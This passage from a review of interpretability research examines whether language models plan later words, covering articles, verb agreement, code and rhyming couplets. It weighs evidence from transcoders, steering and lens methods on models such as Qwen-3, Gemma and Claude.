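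A tie with the text-only methods doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of the kind of story it is writing, because hidden states are computed from the text and a good enough reader of the text could always match them. Such a representation could still narrow the model's later choices. The result is harder to reconcile with Benzon's original claim that the whole course of the story is in place when ChatGPT begins. If a model had already fixed a particular plot that wasn't yet evident in the text, its hidden states should reveal more about later events than the opening does.

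Dong and colleagues found another pattern in which larger features seem to come first. They could predict the answer's length and number of steps best from a model's middle layers, and the animal and the final choice best from later ones. They could predict whether the answer would be right about equally well from all but the first few layers. They see a hierarchy in these results, from basic patterns of behavior to complex decisions about structure. But all these layers process a single token before the model has written anything, so their order doesn't show that the model settles a text's structure before its content as it writes. The order could reflect how much processing each property needs.

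Jung and colleagues also tried to change the course of a story by steering OLMo-3.1-32B along the direction that predicted a change between characters. They added this direction at the end of the prompt and at every token afterwards. At high strengths, the share of such events rose or fell as intended, but the writing got somewhat worse. The same method did not control Gemma-4-31B comparably well, although its hidden states had been the easiest to read of the four models. Even the OLMo result may not reflect a change to a plan made at the beginning, because the steering continued throughout the story and could have influenced each event as the model wrote it.

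## Choosing a small word so that a later word will fit

Planning is hard to test on a whole story because so many words could reflect the plan. It is easier to test when one small word depends on the next, as "an" depends on "accountant" in "is an accountant". If a model chooses "an" because it already expects to write "accountant", it is planning backward from the noun, though only by one word.

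### Articles, verbs and genders

Hanna and Ameisen built three sets of sentences like this. The first has 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which call for "an" and the rest for "a". Each follows a finished example, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist", to prompt the model to continue with an article. The second set has 360 subtraction problems. In one, there were 2 cats and 1 went away, and the model has to continue "Now, there" with "is" or "are" and then a number. The third has 411 Spanish descriptions, and after each one the model has to choose "el" or "la" to match a noun such as "pulpo" (octopus).

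They measured *recall*, the share of sentences calling for a particular word in which the model wrote that word.

| Task | Recall of the commoner word | Recall of the rarer word |
|---|---|---|
| a / an | "a": above 0.8 at every size | "an": zero at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, rising through 4 and 8 billion to above 0.8 at 14 billion |
| are / is | "are": high at every size | "is": very low at 0.6 and 1.7 billion, just below chance at 4 billion, perfect from 8 billion |
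| el / la | "el": high but never perfect | "la": rises with size but never exceeds 0.6 |

The small models could do the subtraction. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct verb, every model continued with the right number. When they supplied the wrong verb, the small models still nearly always gave the right number, even when this produced phrases like "there are 1 dog". These models could work out the number by the time they had to write it, but they didn't use it to choose the verb one word earlier. The models with 14 and 32 billion parameters were more sensitive to agreement between verb and number. After a wrong "is", they tended to write "1" whatever the correct answer was.

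### From "accountant" to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen then used transcoders to trace which features led each model to its choice. In a typical case from the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" are active at the word "is". They strengthen features that raise the score of tokens beginning "acc", and these strengthen features that raise the score of "an". The "accountant" features seem to represent the word wherever it is relevant and to have no special role in planning.

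To test this chain on all the sentences, they identified the planning features automatically. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the last word of the prompt and either raised the score of the planned word or had that word in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. They then set these features to zero where a model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one.

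The results match what backward planning predicts. Setting the features to zero made "an" less probable in sentences that needed it. Multiplying them made "an" much more probable in sentences where the model had wrongly preferred "a". Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

Neither intervention had much effect on sentences that needed "a", although these had about as many planning features as sentences that needed "an". This is probably because "a" is the default. A model that loses its representation of "accountant" falls back on "a", which is wrong, but the same fallback is still right if the lost noun is "therapist". So the noun's representation matters mainly when the article should be "an", and most English nouns take "a". Similarly, in the verb task, the interventions affected only sentences that needed the rarer "is".

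The interventions also help explain why mid-sized models do worse. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, many planning features were active when the model correctly wrote "an", but far fewer were active when it failed. Amplifying the features that were active in those failures often corrected the article. These models therefore seem able to use a planned noun to choose the article, but they don't always activate the noun strongly enough. The two smallest models had few active planning features whether they succeeded or failed.

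In Spanish, the interventions had almost no effect. Hanna and Ameisen found few planning features there, and many of those responded to the English word for the noun, which has no gender and so can't help the model choose between "el" and "la".

### A direct push or a stored phrase

The "accountant" features could raise the score of "an" through an association between the two words, without the model computing which article the noun needs. Each feature adds a vector to the hidden state, and the vector for "accountant" might happen to point partly in the direction that raises the score of "an". If some other part of the model raised the scores of both articles, this small addition would be enough to put "an" ahead of "a".

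Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while holding all the model's other features at their original values, so that the noun could affect the article only directly. Setting the planning features to zero now did less harm, and multiplying them by five lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it. Most of the effect must therefore pass through later features, such as those for "an". In another experiment, they turned up the planning features while the models continued children's stories. The models often wrote the planned word but seldom put "a" or "an" before it, so strengthening the noun's representation does not automatically produce its article.

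Another objection is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word made of several tokens. Writing "an" would then be like writing the first syllable of "accountant", which isn't planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the same mechanism appears in "there is 1 dog left", where features for "1" strengthen features for "is". A model is much less likely to store "is 1" as a word.

Their reply makes the objection unlikely, but it depends on a different task. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, tested articles directly, using words that no model could have stored. They took the token vectors of three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and trained a classifier to tell from a word's vector whether the word begins with a vowel sound. They trained it on words whose spelling matches their sound, such as "apple"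 and "banana", and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". Across the three models, the classifier got 129 of 132 exceptions right, so the vectors encode how a word sounds as well as how it is spelled.

Kim and Lee then invented 500 tokens for each model. They gave each one a vector resembling those of real words, and varied only the part that encodes the first sound. They put the token into a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ..." and asked for an English translation beginning "I saw". As they shifted the first sound from a consonant towards a vowel, the models switched from "a" to "an". The models had never seen these tokens after an article, so they must have applied something like a general rule. However, the token was already in the Chinese sentence, so this experiment doesn't show that the models can anticipate a noun from its meaning.

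Kim and Lee used sentences from Wikipedia and adapted the linear maps of *Future Lens*. From the hidden state just before "a" or "an", the map's five best guesses included the word after the article about 90% of the time, but it did much worse at randomly chosen positions. They then used the map to find the direction in that hidden state that corresponds to the first sound of the word after the article. Changing the state along this direction switched the model's preferred article in 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the model.

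The switching is weaker evidence than it looks. A hidden state that is about to produce "an" also makes the next word likely to start with a vowel. So the direction Kim and Lee found may partly be the direction for "an" itself, and changing it could switch the article without involving the noun. Freezing the other features, as Hanna and Ameisen did, would not settle this. A better test would be to change the predicted noun and check whether the article changes to match.

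Models this small can anticipate a noun, yet the smallest Qwen-3 models never wrote "an" at all. The choice of examples probably explains much of the difference. Kim and Lee studied only cases where the model had already succeeded, meaning its top predictions were correct for both the article and the next word. A small model may anticipate the noun when it is obvious from the context but fail when it has to work the noun out from a definition.

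### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues looked for the same behavior in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote 500 questions about 20 nouns, paired so that one noun takes "an" and the other takes "a", such as "eye" and "heart" or "elephant" and "whale". Steering in both directions gave 20 ordered pairs. Two worked examples, with the answers "a bicycle" and "an airplane", showed the model that it should reply with an article and a noun.

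They steered each model at a single position, trying the question mark and the positions on either side of it. The last word of the question worked best in most cases, though the question mark did in some Llama and Qwen models. In all 23 models, steering towards "heart" made "a" more common and "an" less common, and steering towards "eye" did the reverse.

Steering also made the target noun appear more often, but usually far less often than when the question called for that noun. It worked better on neutral questions such as "What large mammal is endangered?", which either noun in a pair could answer. Maar and colleagues suggest that a model spreads its plan for an answer over several positions and layers, so that changing one position or layer leaves part of the original plan in place.

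A shift in the article followed by a shift in the noun could also have a simpler cause. All the questions used to build the "heart" vector lead to "a", and all those used for "eye" lead to "an", so the steering vector may contain a preference for the article as well as for the noun. Once the model has written "a", it is very unlikely to continue with "eye", so the noun would change even if steering had affected only the article. Hanna and Ameisen's results show that the article strongly influences the noun. When they supplied the wrong article, even the best models wrote the expected noun only 30% to 40% of the time.

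Maar and colleagues dealt with this problem in a smaller experiment on Gemma3 27B. In one question, 4 of 7 keys were lost and the model has to say how many are left. It normally answers "Now there are 3". When they steered it towards "1" at the question mark, it wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. If steering had changed only the verb, writing "is" for the model should have had the same effect on the number. When they tried this, the model never answered "1", so the steering vector must have carried information about the number too.

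That question was unusually easy to steer, however. Across all the test questions with the answer 3, steering produced "is" only 9.4% of the time and "1" 9.0% of the time. Steering in the opposite direction changed "is" to "are" in 52.8% of cases but never changed the number to "3". Because the vector changed the verb without changing the number, it probably encodes singular and plural rather than a planned answer. Maar and colleagues call this evidence of planning suggestive, which seems right. Their experiments on articles show a consistent effect in many models, while Hanna and Ameisen's tracing gives better evidence that the effect runs from the noun to the article.

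### Planning and improvising in code

Computer programs contain similar dependencies, in which an early symbol makes sense only because of a later one. Nainani and colleagues looked for them in Gemma-2-2B, using features from sparse autoencoders. These networks resemble transcoders, but they reproduce the same vector that they read. Their test for planning has three steps:

1. Find the features that lead the model to its next token, keeping enough of them to recover at least 60% of that token's original probability.
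2. Among these, keep the features that also raise the score of a token the model writes later.
3. Subtract those features and let the model write again. If it was planning, the next token changes, at least one token in between changes, and the later token disappears.

They call it improvisation if a feature affects the later token only at the position just before that token. They don't classify a case if the later token already appears in the prompt, or if subtracting the features makes the output nonsensical.

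Nainani and colleagues applied the test to 60 short Python problems that the instruction-tuned model could solve. The test was conclusive for 24 of them, indicating planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. The researchers found no clear rule for which problems led to planning.

In one problem, the model had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. It wrote:

`return sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`

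The "1" near the end picks out the second item, because Python counts from zero. After "marks", the model could have closed the bracket, but the program would then have sorted the pairs by their first item. When Nainani and colleagues subtracted the features for "1", the model closed the bracket, and the program failed. The comma after "marks" therefore has the same role as "an" before "accountant", except that the later token is eight positions away.

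Another of their examples is harder to accept. The model had to write a function to compute tetrahedral numbers, and used the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Subtracting features for the "2" made it depart from the formula at the opening bracket and write a different, incorrect program. Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for "2" back to the word "find" in the instruction "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number". But "find" comes before the words that name the task, so the hidden state there is the same whatever the function is supposed to compute, and can't contain a plan to use this formula. The feature at "find" may affect the program in some other way, such as by representing a general property of programming tasks.

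Even in the sorting example, it is unclear what the "1" features represent. The prompt asks the model to use "the second value", and a feature for that instruction would probably also raise the score of "1". Subtracting it might remove information about the task rather than a plan for a particular token. In both cases, information about a later part of the program affects the comma, but only a plan for the token itself would meet the definition that Nainani and colleagues use.

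The researchers also compared the instruction-tuned model with its base version. The base model solved all 11 problems on which the tuned model improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned model planned. The comparison was bound to favor the tuned model, which scored 100% on both groups because the researchers had chosen only problems it could solve. The difference between the base model's two scores is more informative, though the numbers are small and the planning problems may have been harder.

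The base model's mistakes give a better idea of what tuning changed. On the tetrahedral problem, the base model had features for the correct "2" but also for a minus sign, which led it to a wrong formula. When Nainani and colleagues subtracted the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula. On a problem about arranging digits into the largest possible number, the tuned model prepared to sort the digits, while the base model prepared to use Python's "max" function and failed. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the base model could already plan and that instruction tuning helped it choose better targets.

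Hanna and Ameisen found that base Qwen-3 models with at least 1.7 billion parameters were somewhat better than the instruction-tuned versions at choosing "an", but much worse at choosing "is". They suggest that the article task resembles the text used in pretraining, while the verb task involves arithmetic, which later training emphasises.

### How far ahead, and how general

The distances in these experiments are very short. In the article and verb tasks, the planned word comes immediately after the word that depends on it. Maar and colleagues changed the model's state a few tokens earlier, but the article still came directly before the noun. The distances are longer in the code examples, from two tokens in the digits problem to about a dozen in the doubtful tetrahedral one. This may be because code often leaves few choices for a later token. On ordinary text, the probes in *Where's the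 Plan?* no longer did better than token frequencies at predicting the token eight positions ahead, which is the same distance as from the comma to the "1".

The mechanism can be quite general within a single task. Kim and Lee's models chose suitable articles for tokens they had never seen, and similar experiments on Italian and French articles suggested that models of those languages also anticipate the next word. But a model that plans for one kind of agreement does not necessarily plan for others. The same Qwen-3 models had few planning features for the Spanish task, even though its format is almost the same as that of the English task.

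A Chinese speaker counting cows has to put a measure word before the noun, like "head" in "four head of cattle", and the right measure word depends on the noun. Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten sentences that needed a measure word and replaced the planning features for one noun with those for another. The measure word changed to suit the new noun in 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models. When they blocked the effects through later features, about half of this influence remained, a much larger share than with English articles. They suggest that some measure words are so close in meaning to their nouns that the noun's planning features can directly make the right measure word more likely. Models may therefore solve similar problems in English and Chinese in partly different ways.

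The differences between tasks are larger still. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry rhyme information contribute little when the model answers a question. Hanna and Ameisen describe their models' planning abilities as "piecemeal". In their view, a model learns to plan in a situation if that situation is common enough, and planning improves its predictions enough, to justify using some of its limited capacity. This would explain why planning for English articles appears early and planning for Spanish ones late in models trained mainly for English and Chinese. It also implies that larger models should plan in more situations, including rarer ones in which the later word is further away.

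## What was found inside Claude: rhymes chosen early and unspoken concepts

In the experiments on articles and verbs, the planned word came right after the word that had to fit it. Rhyme is a harder test, because a whole line has to lead up to the rhyming word. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024, completes a couplet. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku, always choosing the most likely token, continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

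The Anthropic researchers expected Haiku to improvise instead of choosing the rhyme first and building the line towards it. They thought features for the rhyme and features for the meaning would combine at the end of the line to make "rabbit" the most likely word.

### Tracing "rabbit" back to its causes

To find out what led Haiku to "rabbit", Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features and used it in place of Haiku's feed-forward networks. For each prompt, they copied the attention weights from Haiku's run and held them fixed. They also added corrections, called error terms, as in the work on the 18-layer model.

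They then drew an *attribution graph*, a map of which features drive which others and, in the end, the output. The strength of the link from feature s to feature t is:

A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

Here a_s is how active feature s is, and w(s → t) is how strongly s acts on t per unit of activity. Because the attention weights are fixed, the links into a feature add up. If a "rabbit" feature receives 3 from a rhyme feature, 1 from a feature for another word and −0.5 from an error term, its total input is 3.5.

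Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues report that this typically removes nine tenths of the features and other nodes, and that the smaller graph explains about 20% less of the model's behavior. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

Nobody can interpret the error terms in such a graph, and because its attention weights are fixed, it shows what information moves between positions but not why the model attends to those positions. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in Haiku itself.

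Part of this test is circular because the procedure holds features at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects on features before that layer match the graph. The researchers therefore rely mostly on changes in what Haiku writes, which are not guaranteed to match it.

### Two candidate rhymes at the line break

The graph for "rabbit" contradicted the researchers' expectation. An important group of features was active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features at "it" activated features for the rhyming sound, which activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then strengthened features at the end of the second line, which raised the word's score.

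Lindsey and colleagues changed these features at the line break and measured the probability of each possible last word. Suppressing the planned words or the rhyme sound, or putting in different ones, strongly affected these probabilities. In one version, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and turned up a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. They tried this at each position in turn, and the last word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

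This result bears on whether a model has to rebuild its plan at every token, as Benzon came to think ChatGPT does. The planned-word features were active only at the line break, six words before "rabbit", so later positions seem to have read the plan from the attention cache. If Haiku had chosen the rhyme again at every word, changing the activations only at the line break should have had much less effect.

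The plan also affected the middle of the line. The researchers' graph for the word "like" showed the same "rabbit" features strengthening features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" changed the words leading up to the rhyme so that they suited "habit" instead. This is backward planning in Hanna and Ameisen's terms, and it begins at least three words before the planned word.

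To see how far the effect went, Lindsey and colleagues had Haiku write the whole second line again, 500 times for each intervention. Haiku changed the structure of the line to reach the new ending, which is hard to explain if the features at the line break affect only the last word.

Suppressing a feature in these experiments can do more than remove it. Elsewhere in the study, the researchers suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, which may push Haiku away from a word. The probability of "rabbit" after suppression therefore doesn't show exactly how much Haiku normally relies on the plan. But a push away from "rabbit" would not by itself explain why the earlier words came to suit "habit".

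### Twenty-five more poems

Lindsey and colleagues next added the features for "rabbit" and "green" to Haiku's activations on a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it normally wrote about "the peaceful night". With the "green" feature it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with the "rabbit" feature it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

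Neither new ending rhymes with "light", so the injected word overrode the rhyme, even though Haiku presumably plans the last word in order to rhyme. Some of the lines also lead up to their endings less well than the carrot couplet does. In three of the four "green" lines that the researchers print, Haiku added "and green" to another adjective, as in "who tried to be helpful and green". These lines show that the feature can make Haiku write "green", but they are weak evidence that it shapes the earlier words, and the line about the lone white rabbit is better evidence of that.

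One of the successful examples printed for "rabbit" ends with "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal more than the exact word. If so, Haiku can choose the idea of an ending slightly before it chooses the wording.

The 70% does not measure how often Haiku plans, because steering can also control an ending that Haiku would otherwise have improvised. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, which is a better guide. In the other half, they could not tell whether Haiku had no plan or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word.

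The researchers estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from these successes. They call the examples existence proofs and expect them to be a biased sample. Even a good graph captures only a small part of what the model does. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Haiku because Anthropic has not released the model's parameters, and attempts to find the same mechanism in open models have had mixed results. The study disproves the claim that language models never plan a later word, but it can't show how much of their ordinary writing depends on such plans.

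### The same couplet in a newer Claude

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) returned to the carrot couplet with Claude Opus 4.6, a larger and newer model. The researchers trained one copy of the model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. The description of the state at the line break repeatedly mentioned "rabbit", along with "habit".

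To test whether Opus used this information, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted the original and edited descriptions back into hidden states, then added the difference between the two to Opus's own hidden state at the line break. When they made this change strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

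The change worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may matter most in a different layer or be spread over several tokens.

The descriptions are less reliable than the steering. They sometimes contain invented details, and the one for this couplet mentions a heading, "Foolish poetry!", that wasn't in the prompt. A copy of Opus that can detect a carrot and a rhyme with "grab it" could also guess the rabbit on its own. The couplet had been public since March 2025, so Opus may have seen it in training. The steering result avoids the first two problems because it depends on what Opus writes, not on the description's accuracy.

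### Words that a model is ready to say

Transcoders and written descriptions both need a lot of extra training. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a simpler method, the *Jacobian lens*. For every token in the vocabulary, it finds a direction in the model's hidden states that tends to make the model output that token, immediately or later.

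The method starts by measuring what a tiny change to a hidden state would do. If the change is in layer ℓ at position t, it can alter the final hidden state at that position and at every later one. A Jacobian is a table of these rates of change. The researchers average it over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all texts and all positions t′ ≥ t

To read a hidden state h, they multiply it by this average and apply the model's usual last step:

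reading = softmax(W × norm(J_ℓ h))

W is the matrix that turns a final hidden state into token scores, and norm rescales the numbers before W is applied. The scores give a ranked list of words. Because the lens averages over many texts, a direction that raises the score of "rabbit" in only one unusual text has little effect on the result. The lens therefore picks out concepts that the model could put into words in many situations, even if it never says them in the present one.

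When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply", it just counted to five. As it counted, the lens showed "halfway" and then "done", along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". The reading switched to the next token only in the last few layers. Sonnet was therefore keeping track of its place in the task, which neither the prompt nor the answer stated. A model could use a similar internal record to represent which stage of a story it has reached. But "halfway" describes progress visible in the numbers so far, and doesn't require a representation of how the answer will end.

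Other words in the lens readings affect what Sonnet writes. Sonnet needs to identify the animal to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", which is not in the prompt or the answer. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the hidden states and left everything else unchanged, Sonnet's answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 questions like this one, swapping the unspoken concept produced the corresponding new answer 70% of the time.

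In another test, users asked a model in seven prompts to think of something and not reveal it yet. While the model was still processing the request, the answer it later gave was typically at or near the top of the readings. A model can therefore have a word ready without writing it, although the word still depends on the text it has read.

If a word appears in the reading, that does not prove that the model plans to say it. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet a list that began with "shark", the lens already showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". After a few more animals, it showed nearly all the animals on the 80-word list, including ones Sonnet had not yet read. Sonnet could not have planned these words, because someone else had written the list. It had recognised the category, and the lens showed words that belong to it.

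The same experiment offers some support for progressive determination. In lists of four 20-word blocks, each category appeared in the readings when its block began, stayed until the block ended, and disappeared within a few words of the next block starting. A larger feature of the text thus remained stable while the individual words changed, as it should if segments of a story draw on different populations of tokens. But Sonnet was reading these lists, so the test doesn't show that it would organise its own writing this way.

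### "Fight" and "light"

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens on a couplet that begins "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and Sonnet then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", Sonnet wrote "morning" instead of "coming" and ended the line with "morning light".

The change from "coming" to "morning" is evidence that the planned rhyme affects the word before it. It tells us less than the carrot couplet about how far ahead Sonnet plans, because the researchers made the exchange at every position. The exchange may have affected Sonnet only just before it wrote "morning", one word ahead of the rhyme. The "light" direction might also raise the score of "morning" directly, since the two words often occur together.

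Comparing the Jacobian lens with other lenses gives better evidence that the information is present early. The *tuned lens* is a similar tool, trained to predict the model's output from each layer. On a set of poems, it recovered almost none of the planned rhymes from the line break, while the Jacobian lens did much better. The difference makes sense if the hidden state contains both a prediction of the next token and a representation of the rhyme. A tool trained only to predict the next token will miss a word planned for the end of the line.

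### What Sonnet can write without these words

If unspoken concepts guide most of a model's writing, suppressing them should make its ordinary text incoherent. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by removing the ten most active directions at each position from the hidden states in a range of layers. They kept the directions for words that Sonnet was already likely to say next, so that they would not simply prevent it from saying those words.

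Sonnet remained fluent. Its next-token predictions at most positions in ordinary text changed much less than its answers to questions with an unspoken step. The effects on other tasks varied.

| Little or no effect | Large effect |
|---|---|
| Answering multiple-choice questions | Answering questions with an unspoken step |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Completing analogies |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Summarising and translating |
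| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Writing sonnets |

When the researchers removed the directions over the widest range of layers, Sonnet's accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell almost to zero. On the other tasks in the right-hand column, it scored well below Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Accuracy on school maths problems fell less when Sonnet wrote out its working, probably because the text then held the intermediate results.

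The fluency result seems at first to support the view that models only choose the next word. Much writing, including some that is quite elaborate, evidently doesn't need the concepts that the lens can find. One example is Claude's ability to break lines at the right width. When Sonnet was just continuing a passage, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping the directions for counts in the forties with those for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the width of a line, numbers appeared in the readings, and the same swap changed Sonnet's answer from 46 to 65.

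But a model can still make larger decisions without these directions, such as which language to write in. In another experiment, Sonnet read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Sonnet named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The language of a text narrows the choice of every word, and Sonnet must represent it somewhere that the swap didn't affect. The concepts found by the lens account for at most 10% of the variation in the hidden states, so many other representations could guide the text.

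The mistakes in ordinary text suggest that some larger features of a text do depend on these concepts. With the concepts removed, Sonnet lost track of things like the topic of a clinical paper and the historical setting of a speech. Its words were still plausible, but they were generic and did not fit the context. Progressive determination predicts this result if a representation of the topic normally narrows the choice of words.

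The rhymes fit that view less well. Haiku had candidates for the last word before it decided on the structure of the line, so a small unit constrained a larger one. A poet who starts from a rhyme also works in this order, but it does not go from the whole to the parts. The fall in the quality of sonnets is also inconclusive, because a model that loses the topic of a poem will write a worse poem even if its plans for rhymes are intact.

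Removing directions from the model's layers seems to harm short stories less than sonnets. When the researchers removed the ten strongest directions from a narrower range of layers, a language model grading Claude Sonnet's stories lowered their marks only slightly. However, the grades were for overall craft, and a story can be vivid and coherent without preparing for its ending.

The lens is also poorly suited to finding a plot. Each of its directions stands for a single token, and a reading is an unordered collection of words. At the start of Benzon's story about Aurora, the lens might show "dragon", "voice" and "calm", but not whether the model had already planned for the voice to calm the dragon.

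## Rhyming in open models: three studies that partly disagree

In 2026, three groups of researchers tested open models, whose parameters anyone can download, on tasks like Claude's carrot couplet. Each group gave a model the first line of a couplet, changed something inside the model at the end of that line, and looked at what it wrote next. Maar and colleagues concluded that planning is universal in language models from 1 billion parameters up. Hanna and Ameisen found that models prepare the rhyme but seldom the words leading up to it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui found that only one of 14 models relied on the line break for its rhyme, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to.

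### Steering 23 models towards a new rhyme

Maar and colleagues wanted a test quick enough to run on many models, because training a cross-layer transcoder takes days of computing even for one modest-sized model. They chose ten rhyme families, such as "-ight" and "-ing", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. They used 85 lines per family to build steering vectors and kept 20 for testing.

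They built the vectors as they did for questions, from the average difference between lines in two families. They added each vector at a single token, trying both the last word of the line and the line break after it, in different layers, and kept whichever combination worked best.

Given the first line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers generated 1,000 steered couplets for each of 20 pairs of rhyme families. In nearly all 23 models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed correctly without steering. Steering fell well short of that rate only in the models that were worst at rhyming without it.

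Steering therefore controls the rhyme, but in most models it worked well only at the last word of the first line, usually in the lower layers. A hidden state at "wing" in a low layer mostly encodes the word itself, so pushing it towards "-ight" is a little like editing the first line. That would change the rhyme even in a model that works out the rhyme only at the end of the second line, from the last word of the first.

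Maar and colleagues also tried to steer towards a particular word, building vectors for "night" and "light" and applying them after a first line ending in "tight". The vectors changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B, a smaller effect than they got by steering towards whole rhyme families. They could mostly control a sound in these models, whereas Lindsey and colleagues had found features in Haiku for individual words, "rabbit" and "habit".

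### Regenerating the last word

A change of rhyme doesn't show that the rest of the line leads up to it. Maar and colleagues checked this with a *regeneration test*:

1. The model writes a second line, with or without steering.
2. The researchers delete the first line and the last word of the second.
3. The model completes what is left, without steering.

For example, after a first line ending in "brick", a model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". In the test, it would receive only "And stood for years, enduring every". Many words could follow, so if the model produced "trick" or another "-ick" word unusually often, the earlier words in the line must have made such a word more likely.

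The researchers set the chance level at the average frequency of the other rhyme families in the same model's completions, and all 23 models beat it. Steered lines led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs, so steering must have changed the words before the rhyme too. Larger models generally rhymed more reliably than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models more reliably than base models.

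This is the best evidence for backward planning in open models, because neither the first line nor the steering is present when the model supplies the last word. But a line's subject can also lead to a rhyme. If the first line ends in "night", the second is likely to be about darkness or stars, and "light" is then a natural last word whether or not the model planned it. The chance level allows for words that are common in general, but not for words that are common with a particular subject. Steering vectors could also carry a subject if the lines used to make them shared one. The researchers replaced some sets of lines in which one last word was too frequent, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

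The test also doesn't show how early a line starts to lead up to its rhyme. "Bathed in a golden" makes "light" likely, but the model may have chosen "light" only when it wrote "golden", one word earlier.

To see when steering affects predictions, Maar and colleagues ran models over the same second line with and without steering and compared the next-token distributions at each position. In one example from Gemma3 27B, steering changed the most likely token after the opening word, "Now", from "it" to "all". The two distributions were still similar overall there, and a large difference appeared only later, at a comma. Steering generally changed predictions at more positions in larger models, but model size had much less effect on where the changes began.

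They then looked for the parts of Gemma2 9B that carry the rhyme into the second line. After "And stood for years, enduring", "every trick" was normally the more likely ending, but steering made "sun and rain" more likely. The score of the new ending's first token minus that of the old ending's was −2.6 without steering and 5.48 with it. When the researchers left the model unsteered and copied in only the outputs of two attention heads from the steered run, the difference rose to 4.61. The two heads therefore recovered (4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6), or 89%, of the effect of steering. Over four couplets, this share ranged from 59% to 93%.

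These heads attend to the last word and the line break of the first line throughout the second line, but they significantly affect the next token only at certain positions, usually towards the end. Although the evidence comes from only four couplets, and the researchers picked positions where steering had a large effect, the pattern suggests that Gemma2 9B has the rhyme available throughout the line and uses it mainly near the end.

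### Qwen-3 looks back when the line is nearly over

Hanna and Ameisen found a similar pattern using a different method. They had Qwen-3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics, so that models could not complete couplets they had memorised. Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters then wrote the second lines. The largest rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, or 80% when counting words that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page".

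The researchers used transcoders to trace what led each model to its rhyming word in up to 100 successful couplets. One began "Fury burns where calm once stayed", and the 14-billion-parameter model continued "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model showed little sign of planning at the start of the second line. About halfway through, features for the approaching end of a line of poetry became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line. This brought features for the "-ayed" sound into the second line, where they stayed active until the model wrote "laid".

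Interventions supported this account. When Hanna and Ameisen turned up the near-the-end features early in the second line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens too soon. Some rhymed repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they reversed those features, the same models rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had always rhymed before. Redirecting the attention of only five heads also reduced rhyming, though by less.

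### Whether a steered line fits its new rhyme

The sound features at the end of the first line were the most likely place for a plan. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied them by −3 and added the features for another couplet's rhyme at seven times their usual strength. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% if a shared vowel counts as a rhyme. This is a substantial effect, since even the larger model normally rhymed only about 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen count it as forward planning.

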